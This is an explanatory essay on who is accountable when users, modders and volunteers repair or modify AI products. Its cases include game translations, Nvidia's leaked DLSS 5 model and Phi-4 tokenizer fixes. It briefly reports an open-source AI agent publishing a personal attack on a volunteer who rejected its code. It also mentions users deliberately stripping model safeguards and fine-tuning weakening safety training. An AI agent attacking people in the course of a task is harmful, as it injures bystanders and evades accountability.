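# Who is accountable when users repair or re-run AI products with their own models

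## What repairing an AI product after release means, and who can be responsible

After-market repair of an AI product is the correction of that product after release by people outside its maker's control. For example, the robotics company Anki launched the home robot Vector in 2018 at $250 as a cross between a toy, a digital pet and a smart speaker. Vector relied on Anki's servers for much of what it did, and Anki went out of business in 2019. The next year, Digital Dream Labs bought the assets, restored the online service, found a way for the robot to work without outside servers and released an open-source kit for designing new functions. De Vries and Abrahamsson, in *A Digital Right to Repair*, treat the episode as evidence that this kind of rescue can work for a niche product. However, Digital Dream Labs charged $10 a month or $125 for life, and many of the first backers were unhappy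 because they had paid for a robot with no subscription attached.

Vector's owners have a working robot again, but it is no longer obvious who they should complain to if it does something wrong. The fault may lie in Anki's design, in the new server software or in a function that a hobbyist wrote with the kit, and the owner has no easy way to tell which.

The maker is whoever first released the model or product. A repairer is anyone else, such as a firm, a volunteer or the owner, who later corrects or changes it, for private use or for others. "Repair" is a slightly awkward word for this because, as de Vries and Abrahamsson point out, software has no clear line between broken and repaired, and a patch that removes one fault can introduce another. Here the word refers to an attempt, whether or not it worked.

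### Output, model and system

Repairers work at three levels. In output repair, someone corrects a model's output, such as a translation or an image, or regenerates it with another model, without changing the original model. Model repair changes the model itself or the files needed to run it. System repair changes the software around the model or replaces a device's whole controller, which is roughly what happened to Vector. The effects of a mistake depend on the level. A badly corrected sentence affects only the text it appears in, while a badly changed model can give a wrong answer to any later question, and a bad controller can move a physical object incorrectly.

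A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good enough. If the maker publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and change it. Makers often don't release the training data, so someone repairing a model may be changing its weights without knowing what data produced them.

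Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, which shifts the weights towards a desired behaviour. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research that put the typical cost of fine-tuning below 1% of the original training cost. They also note that Hugging Face, a site where people share models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones.

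Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks a model with 27 billion weights from about 54 gigabytes to about 14, plus some overhead, so it fits on a good home graphics card. Each weight has to be rounded, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. The rounding changes some of the model's answers.

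These repairs all require a copy of the model file. In a hosted product, the maker or a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, and the user sends inputs and receives outputs through a website or an API (an interface for other programs). The user can correct the output, reword the request or wrap other software around the service. Some hosts also offer fine-tuning, on their own machines and terms. But the user can't inspect the weights, quantise them or keep an older version. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) observe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that providers write service agreements that let them change, withdraw or cancel a product at will.

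Most of this is reversed for a downloaded model. It keeps working if the maker disappears, and the maker can't recall it or push a correction to it. Williams and colleagues expect makers to have less oversight of changes to open models, but say that someone who holds the weights may be better equipped than someone who fine-tunes through an API to find and reduce the risks of their own changes. Repairers who have this access may still not check their work.

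### From maker to bystander

Six roles recur in repairs of AI products. The maker trains and releases the model, and a host runs it. A repairer changes the output, the model or the system, and a distributor, such as a model-sharing site or a forum, passes on the changed version. The user applies it to a task. A bystander is affected without having chosen the product, as a pedestrian is by someone else's driver-assistance software. One person can have more than one role. For example, anyone who fine-tunes a model for private use is both repairer and user.

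Existing maps of the industry cover the upper part of this chain much better than the lower part. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships between about 9,700 actors from more than 13,000 public documents. They mapped organisations, so their map mostly leaves out volunteers with home computers. Williams and colleagues include individual developers in their table of seven kinds of actor, but the table ends with users and omits bystanders. After-market repair largely involves these two groups, volunteers and bystanders.

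### Causing, being to blame, answering and paying

"Responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. A person can cause a harm, in the sense that it would not have happened without something they did. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that blame requires both causation and a faulty action, which in law may be intentional, reckless or negligent. Accountability is the obligation to explain a result, correct it and bear consequences for it. It is owed to what the paper calls a "forum", a term from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A forum, such as a regulator or a journalist, can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral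 Responsibility* warns that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the other senses.

Suppose a volunteer publishes a quantised copy of a medical question-answering model, with a clear note that some answers differ from the original's and that nobody should use it on patients without testing it first. A clinic ignores the note, doesn't test the model, and gives a patient bad advice from it. The clinic is to blame. The volunteer also helped cause the harm but may be blameless. The model is a cause too, but it can't be blamed because it has no intentions. The maker may be the only party able to explain why the original model behaved as it did. Cooper and colleagues accept that an institution may hold an actor accountable for a reason like that, or because the actor can afford to pay, even if it isn't directly responsible for the harm. Who is liable depends on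 the jurisdiction. EU law, for instance, treats a downstream party that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as its provider, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes.

Uncertainty about liability can discourage repairs before any harm occurs. De Vries and Abrahamsson, writing about proposals for a right to repair, consider unclear law the worst situation because nobody dares to do anything. They observe that no manufacturer wants to answer for software that somebody else has substantially altered, and that hardly anyone will attempt a small fix that might make them fully liable.

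Users who repair a faulty AI product themselves get only part of what an injured party might want. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish halting a harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and stopping it before it occurs (prevention). These users spend their own time on recourse and repair. They receive no reparation, and the maker may never hear that anything was wrong.

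### The problem of many hands

In a 1996 paper on accountability in a computerised society, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing makes it easier for harm to occur without anyone taking responsibility. She described four barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, owning software while disclaiming liability for it, and the problem of many hands. The last arises when many people contribute to a system, because the person whose action is closest to the harm is often not the person who made the decision behind it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate this problem at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person making all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers build separate modules and rely on modules from elsewhere. Finished programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault.

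Nissenbaum was writing about contributors who mostly worked for organisations that knew of each other. Cobbe and colleagues extend the problem to chains of independent companies, where each actor can usually see only one step along the chain, perhaps two. They call this limit the accountability horizon. Makers don't know the contexts in which others will use their models, and the people who deploy a model seldom know how its maker trained and tested it. This limited visibility makes it hard to prove who caused a harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which company A supplies data, B trains the base model, C fine-tunes it, D deploys it and a user causes harm. It concludes that existing liability doctrine makes each party's share of the causation difficult to prove.

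Fine-tuning makes this worse because nobody can tell from the finished model what the base model and the added data each contributed. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, with a blended soup. A fine-tuned model is like the soup, since different combinations of base model and added data could have produced the same behaviour. An edited translation is much closer to Lego, since anyone with both files can list the changed lines. The paper also shows that explanations of a model's predictions lose fidelity as the supply chain grows longer and wider, which matters if accountability includes being able to explain those predictions.

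Researchers disagree about how deep the problem goes. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical challenge that people can meet. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible for as long as they last, because nobody available can take on the role of answering for what happens. From 15 papers and 27 expert interviews, they derived 20 conditions that rule out accountability in this way. They detected 17 of them in OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). The chain behind OpenClaw runs from framework developers and model companies through plugin authors to individual operators, under a licence that disclaims liability throughout. When an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected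 its code, the agent was the only visible actor, and its operator could not be identified for over a week.

That test used three public documents and relied heavily on one incident, so it can't establish how common such arrangements are. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that changing an arrangement can make accountability possible again, so the two positions are closer than they first look. An after-market repair with a named repairer and a public record of changes would already be a different arrangement from an anonymous file on a forum.

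### Four questions and an invented example

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Applied to a repaired product, that becomes a short set of questions:

- Who introduced the error?
- Who could have noticed it?
- Who could have corrected it?
- Who chose to put the result into use?

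The choice to use the result is listed separately because neither the maker nor the repairer decided to install an untested copy. Noticing and correcting errors are also listed separately because, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) stresses, both visibility and control are spread along the chain. For example, the reader of a hosted translation service may see the same wrong word every day but be unable to change the model, while the company that can change it may employ nobody who reads the language.

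The following numbers are invented. An AI translation product has 100 errors. A volunteer fine-tunes the model, and the new version removes 80 of them and adds 10 that the original did not have:

100 − 80 + 10 = 30

The repair cut the product's errors from 100 to 30, and most users would gladly take the new version. The maker introduced 20 of the remaining errors and the repair added the other 10, but someone who knows only the two totals can't work out that split. If the repair added *a* errors, it must have removed 70 + *a*, and since there were only 100 to remove, *a* could be anything from 0 to 30. The remaining errors could therefore all be the maker's, or the volunteer could have fixed all of the maker's errors and introduced 30 new ones.

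For a fixed text, comparing the two versions item by item settles the error count. A model has no fixed list of outputs, so a tester can compare versions only on the questions the tester thinks to ask. Even if the comparison finds the 10 new errors, there is no obvious party to approach first about them, as there is with the maker for the 20 old ones. The volunteer's examples changed the model's weights, but the effect of that change depended on the weights the maker had released, and the volunteer never saw the original training data. The maker has little reason to inspect a copy it did not release. The volunteer can withdraw the file, but not the copies that other people have already downloaded.

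Quantisation provides a measured example of a similar effect. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examines "flips", answers that change between a model and its compressed copy. Many individual answers change, but the test score barely moves because gains and losses roughly cancel. A right answer has several wrong ones to turn into, but the model's preference for its chosen answer is weaker, on average, when that answer is wrong. Wrong answers therefore change at least twice as often in percentage terms, and they land on the right option slightly more often than chance would predict. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites later measurements with the same pattern.

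These flips are concentrated on questions where the original model was unsure, which bears on who could have noticed them. In one of the two models that *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) covers, the original gave its preferred answer less than 70% probability on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% of the flips in one 4-bit copy and 90% in another. A repairer who tests a copy can therefore check such questions first, but would miss some flips by checking only those. One of the two copies also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers on which the original had been at least 90% confident.

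### Better for whom

An error count also doesn't show whom the errors affect. Suppose the 80 corrected errors were all in a language the volunteer reads, and the 10 new ones were all in a language the volunteer doesn't read. The product would now be worse for readers of the second language, although nobody decided to make it worse for them. Alignment is how far a system does what its users and the people it affects want, within accepted limits. A repair can improve alignment for the person who makes it while reducing it for someone else.

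Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. Users also sometimes remove safeguards deliberately. A user who regards a model's refusals as a defect will call this a repair, though people whom the unfiltered answers could hurt will call it damage. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes shifting liability from the developer towards deployers and users when someone deliberately removes safeguards. It is uncertain how often such changes lead to real harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases and suggest that this may be partly because a causal link is difficult to prove.

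De Vries and Abrahamsson note that a manufacturer may prefer selling a new device to maintaining an old one, in which case a successful repair serves the owner against the manufacturer's interests. This conflict is much easier to accept than one between the owner and a bystander, who can neither install the repair nor remove it. Anyone who claims that a repair improved a system's alignment has to specify whose interests the system now serves better.

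## Players who redo AI-made graphics and translations in games

Video games are the simplest case of output repair because a bad result seldom does more than spoil an evening, and players can usually undo a change they dislike. Modders, players who alter a game's files, have done this kind of work for decades, so they already had the right tools and habits when games began to include AI-made pictures and text.

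### Misspelt signs in Grand Theft Auto

Rockstar Games released remastered versions of three early-2000s Grand Theft Auto games in November 2021. An outside studio, Grove Street Games, did much of the work. Remastering an old game involves upscaling, which means enlarging the small images that cover its walls and signs, and an AI upscaler has to estimate the missing detail. Errors matter little in brick or grass, but a letter on a shop sign may be only a few pixels wide, and an error can change or erase it. A deli sign in one game's Chinatown, for example, advertised "sops" instead of soups. VGC's *GTA Trilogy removes developer credit following major graphical update* lists poor AI upscaling, and the typos it added to numerous signs and billboards, among the players' main complaints.

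The most notorious mistake changed the 3D shape of a doughnut shop's sign. The sign at Tuff Nut Donuts was a giant hexagonal nut, the kind that screws onto a bolt. According to PC Gamer's *Rockstar fixes GTA Trilogy's busted nuts and bad spelling*, an automated part of the remastering smoothed the corners away, and nobody in production noticed. That step may have used ordinary geometry software, so this was an automation error but not clearly an AI error.

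Modders took about a week to make the fixes listed in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Modders are fixing the GTA Trilogy, from better rain to nut-shaped nuts* (2021). These include a corrected deli window, two patches for rain that had covered the screen in thick white lines, and a nut with its corners restored. The modder who restored the nut, Irastris, gave it eight sides instead of the original six, so the repair replaced one error with a much smaller one. Only PC players could use these patches, according to GameSpot's *The GTA Trilogy Is Being Fixed By Modders*, so everyone else had to wait for Rockstar to fix the game.

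Players didn't wait long for fixes to the most obvious faults. Rockstar released patch 1.03 in late 2021, less than two weeks after it apologised for the state of the games. The patch corrected the nut, a string of misspelt signs and rain that fell indoors during cutscenes. A much larger graphical update followed in 2024. VGC reported that it appeared to build on a 2023 mobile version by a different studio, Video Games Deluxe. The update also removed Grove Street Games' logo and copyright line from the opening screen.

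There is no sign that either official fix drew on the players' work. Rockstar credited no modder in its notes for 1.03, which PC Gamer reprinted in full, and the 2024 improvements seem to have come from Video Games Deluxe. The missing credit is only weak evidence, however. The corrected signs don't show whether Rockstar copied the modders, because both were restoring the same words from the same original games. An eight-sided nut in Rockstar's patch would have suggested copying, but the notes list only a fix to the nut's shape.

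Those originals also make responsibility fairly easy to assign. Rockstar had the correct signs to compare with the new ones, chose to sell the result, and was the only company that could correct the games on every platform. Removing the other studio's name doesn't change that, but later buyers will have more trouble finding out who introduced the errors.

### Machine translation in The Alters

A translation is harder for its users to check, since most of them can't read the original. In The Alters, a 2025 science-fiction game by 11 bit studios, players discovered the use of AI only because somebody had left a chatbot's remarks in the game. PC Gamer's *'Spitting in the face of your international audience'* describes a background screen that still contained a chatbot's introduction to its own revised text, and a similar leftover in the Portuguese translation. The Korean version had no such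 leftover, but Handong Ryu, who says he translated the game into Korean, thought the same section of it had clearly come from a language model without proper editing.

TheSixthAxis' *11 bit Studios releases statement over use of AI in The Alters* reproduces the studio's explanation. The studio said a designer had used AI text as a placeholder on the background screen, and it forgot to replace the text. It had also added a few licensed films at the last minute and had no time to involve its translation agencies, so it used AI to translate them for launch. It did not name the model. The studio said it had always meant to have the agencies redo the translations afterwards, and that this work was now under way.

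11 bit put the affected text at about 10,000 words out of 3.4 million across all languages, or 0.3%. That is a fair measure of how much of the game was affected, but it poorly reflects what some players saw, because the machine-translated words were concentrated in a few films. A person who watched those films in Portuguese got machine translation throughout.

The studio conceded that it should have told players about its use of AI, whatever it decided about the films. Steam, the online store that sold the game, already required developers to disclose AI content, but at the end of June the game's page still had no notice. Failing to disclose was also unfair to translators. Lucile Danilov, the localisation specialist who publicised the Portuguese example, could only guess whether an agency or the studio had produced it, and PC Gamer observed that credited translators may lose reputation over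 lines they never saw. This was a small case of the problem of many hands, and it was resolved once the studio explained who had done what. The studio also arranged the repair, although it was players and translators who had found the fault.

### Three fan translations

Many Japanese games never had an English version. Fan translators extract the Japanese text, translate it and publish a patch that players apply to their own copies. They usually do this without the copyright owner's permission. A fan who uses a model to write the translation becomes the maker of a small AI product, and the people who later correct the text are its repairers.

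Segagaga is a comedy role-playing game from 2001 in which the player tries to save the games company Sega from ruin. Fans were trying to translate it by 2006. The Dreamcast Junkyard's *Segagaga has Finally Been Translated into English* (2026) attributes their repeated failures to technical obstacles, not a shortage of translators. The game used a font built into the Dreamcast console and a Japanese encoding with two bytes per character, so English text came out ugly and too wide. One hacker made the game accept single-byte Latin text. Another moved the font into the game's program file, where the team could edit it.

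The English patch came out in February 2026. Exxistance, who led the project, had produced a first draft with DeepL and ChatGPT 4o and 4.5 so that artists and testers could follow the story while they worked. Accounts of the next step differ slightly. The Dreamcast Junkyard wrote that the machine text was for testing and that human translators took over for the actual translation. Exxistance wrote in the project's notice, quoted at length in isaact's blog post *SEGAGAGA (Finally) Gets an English Translation* (2026), that human translators spent months reviewing the draft itself. The professional translator iiotenki, in *What's Not Yours Isn't Theirs, Either*, calls this machine translation post-editing, where a person checks the machine's draft against the original and corrects it. The distinction matters because an editor may well keep a sentence that looks acceptable but that nobody translating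 directly from the Japanese would have written.

The review seems to have been serious work. In an interview for Sega Saturn Shiro's *Segagaga Fan Translation Is Available Now!* (2026), Exxistance described spending about a month and a half on the negotiation scenes. These had more than 1,000 combinations of questions and answers, many of them jokes that had to fit a character limit. The team traced one obscure word, "Dolmexica", to an earlier manga by the game's director. Exxistance also said that professional translators helped with the review.

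nE0sIghT, who made the Langrisser V translation patch, doesn't know Japanese and relied entirely on newer models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.5) to translate the script and check names and terms against common fan usage. nE0sIghT used an existing fan guide only as a reference. The retro-gaming site Time Extension quotes nE0sIghT as admitting that no human had proofread the text and that it could contain mistakes.

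A developer called closedsockets used AI extensively to draft and revise an English translation of Tricolore Crise, a Dreamcast role-playing game from 2000, working from a spreadsheet of lines arranged by scene. Time Extension reports that closedsockets released an early test version, asked players to report mistranslations, awkward context and text that ran off the screen, and published version 1.0.0 a couple of days later. That left volunteers hardly enough time to play through a long game and compare it with the Japanese.

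| Translation | Models | Human review | Disclosure | Materials for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alters (films only) | No model named | None before release | After players found it | None; the studio arranged replacements |
| Segagaga | DeepL, ChatGPT 4o and 4.5 | Months, with professional translators | Notice on the download page at release | Translation tools |
| Langrisser V | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, ChatGPT 5.5 | None | At release, including the lack of proofreading | Patch, tools and source code |
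| Tricolore Crise | No model named | Public call for corrections | In a forum post | Translation tools |

### How good the translations are

Many players complained soon after release that Segagaga's English translation was poor, while others were happy just to be able to play the game. In a Time Extension poll of 723 self-selected voters, 65% said the use of AI bothered them and 26% said it didn't. The question was about the use of AI rather than the translation's accuracy, so the result can't show how many lines are wrong.

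*Can LLMs Help Sun Wukong in his Journey to the West?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on quality, from a different game. The researchers used human evaluations and automatic scores to assess language models' translations of the Chinese game Black Myth: Wukong. They found the models comparable to human translators in accuracy and fluency, but worse on culture-specific terms and offensive language, which the models translated too literally. The evaluations also led the researchers to doubt that automatic scores, or a widely used scheme for classifying translation errors, can measure creative translation properly. People disagreed about which kind of translation they preferred, so no single style would have suited everyone.

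This was a case study of one game, and nE0sIghT used newer models than any available at the time. But the weakness it identified is serious for Segagaga, because much of the game's humour depends on Japanese puns and decades-old references to Sega. This also makes errors in a repair harder to count, since competent translators can disagree about whether a rewritten joke is a mistake, even if they would all agree that "Sops" is wrong.

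### Whether a bad first patch keeps out a better one

iiotenki argues that most games get translated into a given language only once, so the first version determines how that audience knows the work and the people who made it. This is a reply to defenders of AI patches, who often say that a rough translation is better than none. In Aftermath's *Fan Translations Still Are Being Done The Hard Way*, the fan translator But Thou Must says most interested players won't care about a later human version, because they will have already played the game. A first patch can also discourage translators, since much of the appeal of this unpaid work is making a game playable in English for the first time. When the Tricolore Crise patch appeared, a hacker and translator called Yuvi had been working on the same game with a separate team "for some time now", and described the release as a slap in the face.

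The AI translators answer that anyone can improve what they have released. All three published their tools, and Exxistance invited other translators to use them for a new version of Segagaga. Hilltop, a veteran fan translator, disagrees in Time Extension's *The Quality Will Be Bad, But Who Cares, Right?* (2026). In Hilltop's experience, nobody fixes the translations later, because public attention has moved on. Hilltop also argues that a draft saves no time if a translator has to check every line against the Japanese and then rewrite it, and that the job has about as much prestige as a janitor's.

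Hilltop is probably right about the labour, since open tools can't supply a person who reads Japanese and wants to spend months on somebody else's draft. But they do remove the technical obstacles that had held up Segagaga for about twenty years. Someone who dislikes the AI-based version can now ignore its text, keep the hackers' work and start again from the Japanese, which is a far easier project than fans faced in 2006.

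The AI translation of Tricolore Crise is much harder to defend, because another team was already working on the game. The patch may have given players a rough translation sooner but deprived them of a good one. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what would have happened to each game without an AI patch, and there is little evidence on that beyond anecdotes. Games do sometimes get a second translation. Thou Must's own recent project was Kamaitachi no Yoru, a 1994 mystery that had already reached English-speaking players through a remake with altered names and a different setting. But that game was exceptionally influential and sold 750,000 copies, and an obscure one would probably not get the same attention.

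Players may not find a correction, even a good one. Shacknews' *ROMhacking to move to news-only, no longer accepting other submissions* (2024) reported that the website ROMhacking, which had collected fan patches since 2005, stopped accepting them in August 2024. In its statement, the site mentioned the many other places online to store files. When patches are spread across many sites, a player who follows a link from an old news story can easily install the first version without learning that a better one exists.

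### What fan translators disclose

Steam has since clarified its disclosure form for developers. According to 80 Level, the form expressly covers localisation, and PC Gamer quotes it as applying to AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players." Whoever publishes the game on Steam must make the disclosure. A fan patch on a code-sharing site doesn't ship with the game, so its author can choose how much to disclose.

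The Segagaga team disclosed its use of AI only on the download page, at release. Sega Saturn Shiro later added a note saying it hadn't known about the AI use when it published its article. The article's author is also credited as a tester on the patch, which suggests that even some testers didn't know where the game's text had come from. One reader respected the team for admitting it despite an inevitable backlash. That backlash gives other teams a reason not to disclose their own use of AI.

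Human translators have started to advertise that their patches were made without AI. Aftermath found several recent examples, including one credited to "only genuine stupidity". Such a label doesn't show how carefully a team worked. nE0sIghT gave players more information than most by disclosing both which models wrote the text and that nobody had checked it.

The Langrisser V patch also exposes a gap in accountability. The models introduced whatever errors it contains. nE0sIghT chose to publish it but couldn't have noticed most of them, and neither can most players. Someone who reads Japanese could find and correct them, but has no obligation to. If a player asks why a character says something odd, nE0sIghT can explain how the text was produced and ask a model to try again, but can't judge whether the new line is better.

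### Nvidia's leaked renderer

Grand Theft Auto modders removed mistakes that an automated process had introduced into hand-made art. By contrast, modders in August 2026 used an AI model to change hand-made art.

The model belonged to DLSS 5, made by the chip company Nvidia. Earlier versions of DLSS mainly made games run faster by drawing fewer pixels and using AI to fill in the rest. When Nvidia announced DLSS 5 in March 2026, it described a model that uses the colours of each finished frame and data on movement in the picture to add more realistic lighting and materials. Skin, hair and fabric change the most. Nvidia promised that game developers could adjust the strength of the effect and exempt parts of the picture from it. But many people complained that the demonstrations replaced the artists' style with a generic one.

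A file containing the model's trained weights turned up among the installation files of the basketball game NBA 2K27 soon after early access began. TechSpot reported that modders were already testing it in Control, an action game by the studio Remedy. A new version of a modding tool called RenoDX soon let people apply the model to any game that supported high-quality upscaling and adjust the strength of the effect with sliders. At first, only Nvidia's newest graphics cards could run the leaked model, but modders quickly adapted it for the previous generation.

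Faces attracted most of the attention. A before-and-after picture of Ellie, from The Last of Us Part 2, drew the comment "Made her look 40", according to VGC's *'This is horrifying'*. Gear Live's *Nvidia's DLSS 5 Ships September 3* (2026) describes examples in which Control's heroine Jesse Faden, who is supposed to be 28, looks much older, and cites a test in which the game fell from 71 frames per second to 35. Other players were delighted, and TechRadar reported a marked turnaround in opinion among some of them. All of them were judging unfinished software in games that nobody had prepared for it. TechSpot noted that only one of three planned presets was available, and that some modders had applied the software much more lightly than others.

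Nvidia officially released DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 in September, after the game's studio, Visual Concepts, tuned it. In The Verge's *Nvidia will officially bring DLSS 5 to older GPUs*, the company confirmed that it also planned to support the previous generation of cards, which modders had already done without permission. Nvidia gives players an on-off switch instead of the modders' sliders. Developers get the finer controls and may pass some of them on to players.

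### Who answers for a changed face

Suppose a player runs the leaked model in Control and Jesse Faden looks forty. Nvidia's model drew the new skin without the settings and masks that an artist at Remedy might have chosen. Nobody can tell from the picture how much of the change comes from the model itself and how much from the missing settings and masks. The modders connected the model to the game, and the player may have turned the slider up. Remedy contributed only the original face, which is unchanged underneath.

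A player can see the change at once, and undo it, by switching the effect off, but someone who sees only a video can't. VGC pointed out that one widely available comparison of cutscenes from Final Fantasy 7 Rebirth used another graphics mod even in the version with DLSS 5 off, so viewers who took that version for the original game were mistaken. The RenoDX modders could choose gentler defaults, but Remedy had no control over the tool, and Nvidia couldn't recall the copies already in circulation.

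For private use, the player is mainly responsible, because they chose to install the effect and keep it on. The modders are responsible for how they present it, and should make clear that it is unfinished and that the game's makers haven't approved it. Nvidia is responsible for the model's general tendencies, though it has a good excuse for results in games it never offered to support. Someone at Nvidia or at the makers of NBA 2K27 presumably left the file where players could find it, but that mistake has little to do with how the effect renders Jesse's face.

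An official release shifts most of the responsibility to the studio. Edward Liu, a research director at Nvidia, defends the model by saying that the same input always gives the same result, so a character remains the same character. Gear Live replies that artists never feared randomness. They care where a shadow falls, and a filter that moves it the same way every time still overrides their choice. Gear Live seems right about the art, but consistency does help with accountability. A studio can inspect typical scenes before release and expect players to see much the same thing, so it can't easily blame the model for a face it approved. A busy studio may still leave Nvidia's default settings in place, in which case Nvidia has made most of the artistic decisions.

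The low stakes make this simpler. Nobody needs compensation for an ugly face that a player can remove by pressing a button, so it hardly matters that the exact causes can't be separated. Remedy's artists have a reasonable complaint if people circulate altered pictures as the artists' own work, but a caption saying the pictures were altered would resolve most of it. The athletes in NBA 2K27 have a slightly stronger complaint, because the game uses scans of their faces and they can't turn off a result they dislike on other people's screens.

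Easy reversal helps much less with translations. Deleting the Langrisser V patch restores the Japanese text, which is no use to the people who needed the patch, and players who have already heard a badly translated joke can't hear it fresh. Players also have to notice an error before they can decide to reverse it. Anyone who knows a character can see that the face has been aged, but someone who reads no Japanese can't tell which lines of Langrisser V to distrust.

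## Volunteers who fix faults in open-weight models

The makers of open-weight models publish a few small text files along with the weights. Software uses these files to run the model, and one wrong line in them can spoil its answers. Outsiders often find such errors first, because anyone can open the files and compare them with the model's behaviour. Correcting the files is the mildest form of model repair because it leaves the weights unchanged.

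The best-documented example is Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights that Microsoft officially released in January 2025. The brothers Daniel and Michael Han soon found several faults in its files. They run Unsloth, which makes software for running and fine-tuning models, and every repair they publish also advertises that software. Their own account of a fix is therefore weaker evidence than the maker's decision to adopt it.

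### Tokenizers, stop tokens and chat templates

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Most tokens are words or parts of words. A few are special markers that don't occur in ordinary writing, such as one for the end of a document and another for the end of a speaker's turn in a chat.

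The model produces one token at a time and can signal that it has finished only by producing a stop token. The maker lists one or more stop tokens in a settings file, and the software ends the reply when one appears.

A chat template is a short program that joins the messages of a conversation into a single text, with markers showing who wrote each one. Before the model replies, the template normally adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the template produces a different layout from the one the model learned in training, the answers can get worse without any error message, and the user may conclude that the model is bad.

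### What the Han brothers found

Daniel and Michael Han (2025), in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, counted four bugs, which they described under three headings.

Phi-4 normally closed a chat reply with the end-of-turn marker, but the tokenizer's settings named the end-of-document marker as the stop token. Software that followed those settings ran past the end of the reply and left stray markers in the text. The brothers fixed this by making the end-of-turn marker the stop token. The programmer Simon Willison had noticed odd suffixes in his own experiments, and he wrote in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* (2025) that the brothers' findings explained them.

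Another fault affected people who fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning software processes several examples at once and needs them to be equally long, so it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones and ignores those tokens when it measures the model's errors. Phi-4's files used the end-of-document marker both for padding and for stopping. The software therefore ignored the real end of each example as well, so the fine-tuned model might never learn to stop. The brothers switched the padding to a token that Microsoft had never used in training.

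The chat template also wrongly opened an assistant turn every time, even when the calling software had not requested one. Many programs that run models add this opening themselves when they need it, so the template's version could conflict with theirs. The corrected template added the opening only on request.

The evidence that these changes improved accuracy is fairly thin. The brothers wrote that the changes had greatly increased accuracy, and cited a public Hugging Face leaderboard on which their version did about as well as Microsoft's or better. They also showed results from two Reddit users, one who ran a private multiple-choice test and one who asked for a drawing of a house in text characters. In its release notes, Unsloth (2025) claimed only that the fixes "sometimes increase accuracy". Windows Report's *Microsoft's latest Phi-4 is plagued by at least 4 bugs* put the loss of accuracy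 from the bugs at roughly 5–10%, but the brothers' article doesn't contain that figure.

On one leaderboard, Unsloth's repaired 4-bit copy of Phi-4 scored well above Microsoft's official 16-bit model. Rounding the weights shouldn't make a model better, so the faults that Unsloth repaired had probably lowered Phi-4's scores on those tests more than the rounding did.

### Microsoft's review, and a fault in the repair

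In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, Microsoft employee gugarosa proposed adding the fixes to the official files and ran extra tests to check that the model lost no ability. During the review, a user asked whether a new stop token could disrupt the model's output. gugarosa replied that Microsoft was testing this because the end-of-document marker had appeared in Phi-4's early training. Microsoft then merged the changes.

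The worry was justified. By July 2026, Microsoft's repository contained a proposal to undo part of the repair. Its author had found that Phi-4 often ends short answers with the end-of-document marker. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", for example, the model gave that marker a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-turn marker 0.27. The official settings listed both markers as stop tokens before the repair, but only the end-of-turn marker afterwards. The software therefore missed the end of the answer, and the model continued with unrelated text until it reached the length limit.

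The proposal would restore both stop tokens and keep the other fixes. Its author reproduced the fault in old and new versions of two programs for running models. Both accounts of Phi-4 can be correct, since a model may end different replies with different stop tokens.

This repair removed some errors and added another, as in the invented example of the volunteer and the translation model. But the new error was easy to attribute, because the file's history shows which change removed the second stop token. Microsoft bears most of the responsibility. The Hans had suggested which marker to use, but Microsoft knew how it had trained the model, and it tested the change and chose to publish it.

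Accepting the repair did not prevent a similar mistake in Phi-4-mini, a smaller model in the family. Unsloth found that this model also used one token for both padding and stopping.

### gpt-oss and Mistral Medium 3.5

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 with a software library, Harmony, that formats conversations correctly. Most programs use the chat template instead. For its guide to the models, *gpt-oss*, the company Unsloth ran the same conversation through both and found that the template added stray backslashes to some requests for outside tools, inserted extra line breaks and mislabeled some of the model's reasoning. Unsloth reports that OpenAI adopted some of its fixes, and links to the change in OpenAI's repository.

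Users also reported problems to OpenAI directly. One noticed that the template ended earlier replies with a different marker from the one in OpenAI's written guide, and concluded that the template was wrong. An OpenAI employee answered that the guide was wrong and promised to correct it. If the user had changed a private copy of the template to match the guide, the change would have introduced a fault.

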